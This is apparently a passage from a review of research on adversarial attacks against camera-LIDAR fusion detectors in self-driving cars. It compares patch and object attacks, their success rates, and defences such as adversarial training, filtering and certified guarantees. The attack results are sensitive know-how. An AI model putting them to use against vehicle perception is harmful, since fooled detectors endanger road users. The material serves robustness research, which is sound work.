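Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, had already attacked the camera side of AVOD, another fusion detector. By changing the pixels of each image separately, they hid 94.2% of the vehicles it had detected. They also wanted a single patch that worked on any vehicle. EOT was the obvious method, but they found it difficult to transform an image and modify the LIDAR data to match, so they averaged over recordings of different vehicles instead of transformations of one.

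The patch hid 64.0% of vehicles, while patches of random noise hid none. The optimisation used the validation images, and the paper reports no separate test set, so the patch may do worse on new vehicles.

In another experiment, they took 600 recordings and paired every image with every point cloud, which gave 360,000 combinations, nearly all of them mismatched. AVOD still placed 91% of the boxes correctly according to the LIDAR, so it seems puzzling that a small change to the matching image can make it fail.

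An attack on the camera image can lower the detection score more than an unrelated image would, because the attack pushes every feature in the harmful direction, while the changes from an unrelated image mostly cancel out. Suppose 100 image features each have a weight of 0.02 in the final score, and the LIDAR evidence puts the score 1 point above the detection threshold. If an unrelated image moves each feature up or down by 1 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.2, and the detector still finds the object. If an attack moves every feature by 1 in the harmful direction, the score falls by 2 and the detector misses the object.

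Tests with random noise and swapped images can therefore show which sensor a model normally relies on, but not that an attack through the other sensor will fail. However, Park and colleagues found that making a model detect a nonexistent object took far more distortion than hiding a real one, probably because the LIDAR data contained no matching object.

### Fooling a separate camera detector

In the *Agent-OBJ* experiments, Li and colleagues searched for simulated pedestrian-like figures that would fool an image detector, a camera-LIDAR fusion detector, or both. The experiments at first seem to contradict the earlier results.

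| Search aimed at | Image detector missed | Fusion detector missed | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary figure) | 5.0% | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| Image detector | 78.0% | 23.0% | 20.3% |
| Fusion detector | 15.0% | 87.0% | 13.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 96.0% | 64.0% |

Figures designed to fool the image detector, YOLOv10x, hardly affected the fusion detector, which missed them 23% of the time, compared with 20% for ordinary figures. But YOLOv10x is a separate network from the fusion detector's own image branch, whereas Tu and colleagues and Cheng, Choi and colleagues had gradients from the fusion models they attacked. An attacker may therefore be able to defeat a fusion model through its camera input, but fooling a different camera detector isn't enough.

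The search aimed at both detectors fooled the fusion detector more often than the search aimed at that detector alone. Adding a second goal can't improve the best possible result for the first, so the single-target search probably didn't find the best result, and the 87% is therefore not an upper limit.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

| Study | Data that change | One example has to work on | What the study measures | Result |
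|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2021 | Image and LIDAR | One recorded scene | Both detectors miss the object | 91% to 100% |
| Tu and colleagues, 2021 | Image and LIDAR | Every vehicle in a dataset | Car missed or false object reported | 34.7% and 49.8% |
| Park and colleagues, 2021, pixel changes | Image | One image | Vehicle missed | 94.2% |
| Park and colleagues, 2021, patch | Image | Many vehicles | Vehicle missed | 64.0% |
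| Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023 | Image | One driving scene | Fall in precision or confidence | 0.824 to 0.353 for one detector |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Image and LIDAR | One moment, four angles | Both detectors miss the figure | 64.0% |

A rate of 49.8% for one object on tens of thousands of vehicles may be more worrying than 100% for cones optimised separately for each scene. The two 64% results are not comparable, because one is for a patch that changes only the image and the other is for simulated figures that have to evade two detectors.

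Quoting an older attack's results in a new paper doesn't necessarily make for a fair comparison. Li and colleagues list the attack by Cao and colleagues with miss rates of 18.6% for the image detector, 44.2% for the fusion detector and 20.9% for both at once. These figures can't all be right if they come from the same trials, because the two detectors can't both miss an object more often than the image detector misses it. Li and colleagues also warn that the earlier methods assumed different kinds of access. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that the newer attack is three times as effective.

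### Does adding a camera make a detector safer?

Fusion helps against attacks aimed at the LIDAR. In tests by Tu and colleagues on the KITTI and XENITH datasets, such attacks succeeded about 33% of the time on each dataset against the LIDAR-only detector. Against the fusion detector, they succeeded only 10.1% of the time on KITTI and 15.3% on XENITH, evidently because the camera supplied information that the attack had not damaged. The 2020 tests by Wang, Wu and colleagues on separately altered sensor data also suggested that fusion helps.

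But an attacker can choose the weaker sensor. When Tu and colleagues targeted both branches, adding a camera to the LIDAR detector made it much easier to attack on XENITH (49.8% with the camera against 32.6% without) and made little difference on KITTI (34.7% against 33.2%).

A camera can add little to a fused model's normal precision and still expose the model to attack. Cheng, Choi and colleagues list published precision scores for BEVFusion-PKU of 0.227 with the camera alone, 0.649 with the LIDAR alone and 0.679 with both. Adding the camera raised precision by only 0.030, but it also made the model vulnerable to the road patch. The gain was larger for BEVFusion-MIT, from 0.576 to 0.664.

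Fusion looks only modestly better than a camera-only system. The vehicle patch lowered the fusion detectors' confidence by 79% on average and the camera-only detector's by 90%, but the patched vehicle fell below the detection threshold either way.

A late-fusion system whose rule is to keep every object found by either detector will still detect a car that a patch hides from the camera, as long as its LIDAR detector finds the car. But it also keeps the false detections from both, which could cause unnecessary braking. A network that merges features has no such rule, so corrupted image features can outweigh good LIDAR evidence.

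Few studies address either view. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception from 2019 to 2025. Only 15 included real-world tests, and only seven concerned fusion. Four of those seven covered physical objects or patches. Two others attacked the system that estimates the car's own position, and one injected false signals into the LIDAR, which is a different threat. Khan and colleagues also found that papers often recommend fusion as a defence against a single-sensor attack without testing whether it works.

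### Compression, filtering and adversarial training

Tu and colleagues tested three defences for their fusion detector on XENITH. The last column shows average precision on ordinary data, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Defence | Car missed | False object | Either error | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 11.8% | 49.8% | 84.6 |
| JPEG compression | 43.2% | 9.5% | 49.6% | 84.5 |
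| Adversarial training | 7.8% | at least 7% | 15.0% | about 84.1 |
| Adversarial training and feature denoising | 3.6% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 84.0 |

JPEG compression removes fine detail from an image, which can destroy an adversarial pattern that depends on it. Tu and colleagues suggest that this defence failed here because their object had to work in many poses and so couldn't rely on fine detail. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stripe 1 centimetre wide covers one pixel at 10 metres but half a pixel at 20 metres, where it blends into its neighbours. Averaging over both distances during optimisation favours broader patterns, which JPEG preserves.

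The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have optimised a second object for a single pose and compared how compression affected images of both. The object's design may also have contributed, since each triangle had only a 5 × 5 grid of colours, which limits how fine the pattern can be.

Adversarial training worked much better. The object was updated five times for every update to the detector, so the detector kept learning from a changing attack. Feature denoising adds blocks to the image network that average each feature with similar features elsewhere in the picture, which weakens isolated disturbances. Together the two defences reduced missed cars by 92%, to below the rate that a random object caused in the undefended detector.

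False objects fell by only 36%. Tu and colleagues think this is because many false objects come from wrong links between LIDAR points and pixels, which training doesn't correct. They suggest designing fusion modules that account for 3D geometry and the time of each measurement. They also warn that adversarial training may not protect against kinds of attack the detector hasn't encountered.

Cao and colleagues had less success with their defences. Median smoothing, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbours, lowered the cone's success rate from 100% to 66% without making the system miss ordinary cones. Heavier processing eventually raised the attack's success rate, because the detectors began to miss ordinary cones. They didn't optimise new cones against the filters, so the 66% may overstate the protection.

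They also retrained the camera detector on adversarial benches, which lowered the attack's success rate to 69%. Adversarial training with two attack steps lowered it only to 95%, even after 900 passes through the data, possibly because two steps produced objects too weak to learn from. Tu and colleagues continually updated one object, so its strength built up during training, which may explain part of the difference in results. Tu and colleagues also defended a different detector against a different kind of object.

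Park and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed pixels in the camera image. The attack's success rate was 94% with no defence and 92% after training on ordinary distortions such as fog and snow. A loss function and a fusion layer designed to tolerate noise in one sensor lowered the rate to 80%, and adversarial training lowered it to 63%. Both of the more effective defences also made AVOD less accurate on ordinary data.

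The choice of image network may help against patches in the background. The two detectors that failed with the road patch use a Swin Transformer, which combines information from across the image. At least three of the other four fusion detectors use ResNet, whose filters cover small neighbourhoods. When Cheng, Choi and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet, its vulnerable areas became more concentrated on the objects. They compared maps of vulnerable areas but didn't repeat the patch attack, so the benefit still needs a direct test. Switching to ResNet probably wouldn't stop a patch on the object, since that attack also worked on the detectors with ResNet.

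### Guarantees for fused sensors

All these defences could fail against stronger attacks than the ones used to test them. Certified methods instead prove a minimum level of performance for every change in a defined set. *COMMIT*, the noise-and-median method by Huang, Chu and colleagues, does this for a car ahead that turns or moves. The next table shows the share of 62 simulated scenes for which it gives a guarantee. A confident detection has a score of at least 0.8, and an accurate box has an overlap score of at least 0.5.

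| Detector | Sensors | Turn up to 30°, confident detection | Turn up to 30°, accurate box | 10 to 15 m away, confident detection | 10 to 15 m away, accurate box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LIDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | 99.7% | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |

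For turning cars, FocalsConv has the best results for confident detection and CLOCs for an accurate box. The guaranteed minimum of 99.7% for MVX-Net must be an error, because it is higher than the 93.5% the detector scored when the team tested it on the same turns.

Fusion didn't always give better results than LIDAR alone. For turns of up to 20 degrees, the LIDAR-only detector had a guaranteed accurate box in every scene, while the fusion model CLOCs had one in 69.4% of scenes. The LIDAR-only detector's scores of zero for confident detection are partly due to the threshold of 0.8, because its confidence could fall below that level while its boxes stayed accurate.

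A score of zero doesn't prove that a detector fails, either, because the proof may be too conservative. The method could guarantee none of MVX-Net's boxes, yet they stayed accurate in every scene at the worst rotation the team's search found.

The guarantees cover simulated 64-by-87-pixel images of an ordinary car in which only one angle or distance changes. For turns of up to 30 degrees either way, the method divides the range into 600 steps and uses 1,000 noisy samples for each, or 600,000 samples per scene. Dividing a second property just as finely would give 360,000 combinations to sample instead of 600. The rooftop object's shape alone has 486 adjustable numbers, and allowing just two values for each would give about $10^{146}$ combinations.

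The added noise doesn't protect against a strong patch either. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a patch of 5 by 5 pixels changes all three colour values of each pixel by 0.5. The total distance is $0.5 \times \sqrt{75} = 4.3$, about 17 times the noise level of 0.25 used for turning cars. In the formula for the guarantee, this replaces the median with the percentile $\Phi(-17)$, which is practically zero. The guarantee then gives no useful bound on the detector's confidence, even if the LIDAR data haven't changed.
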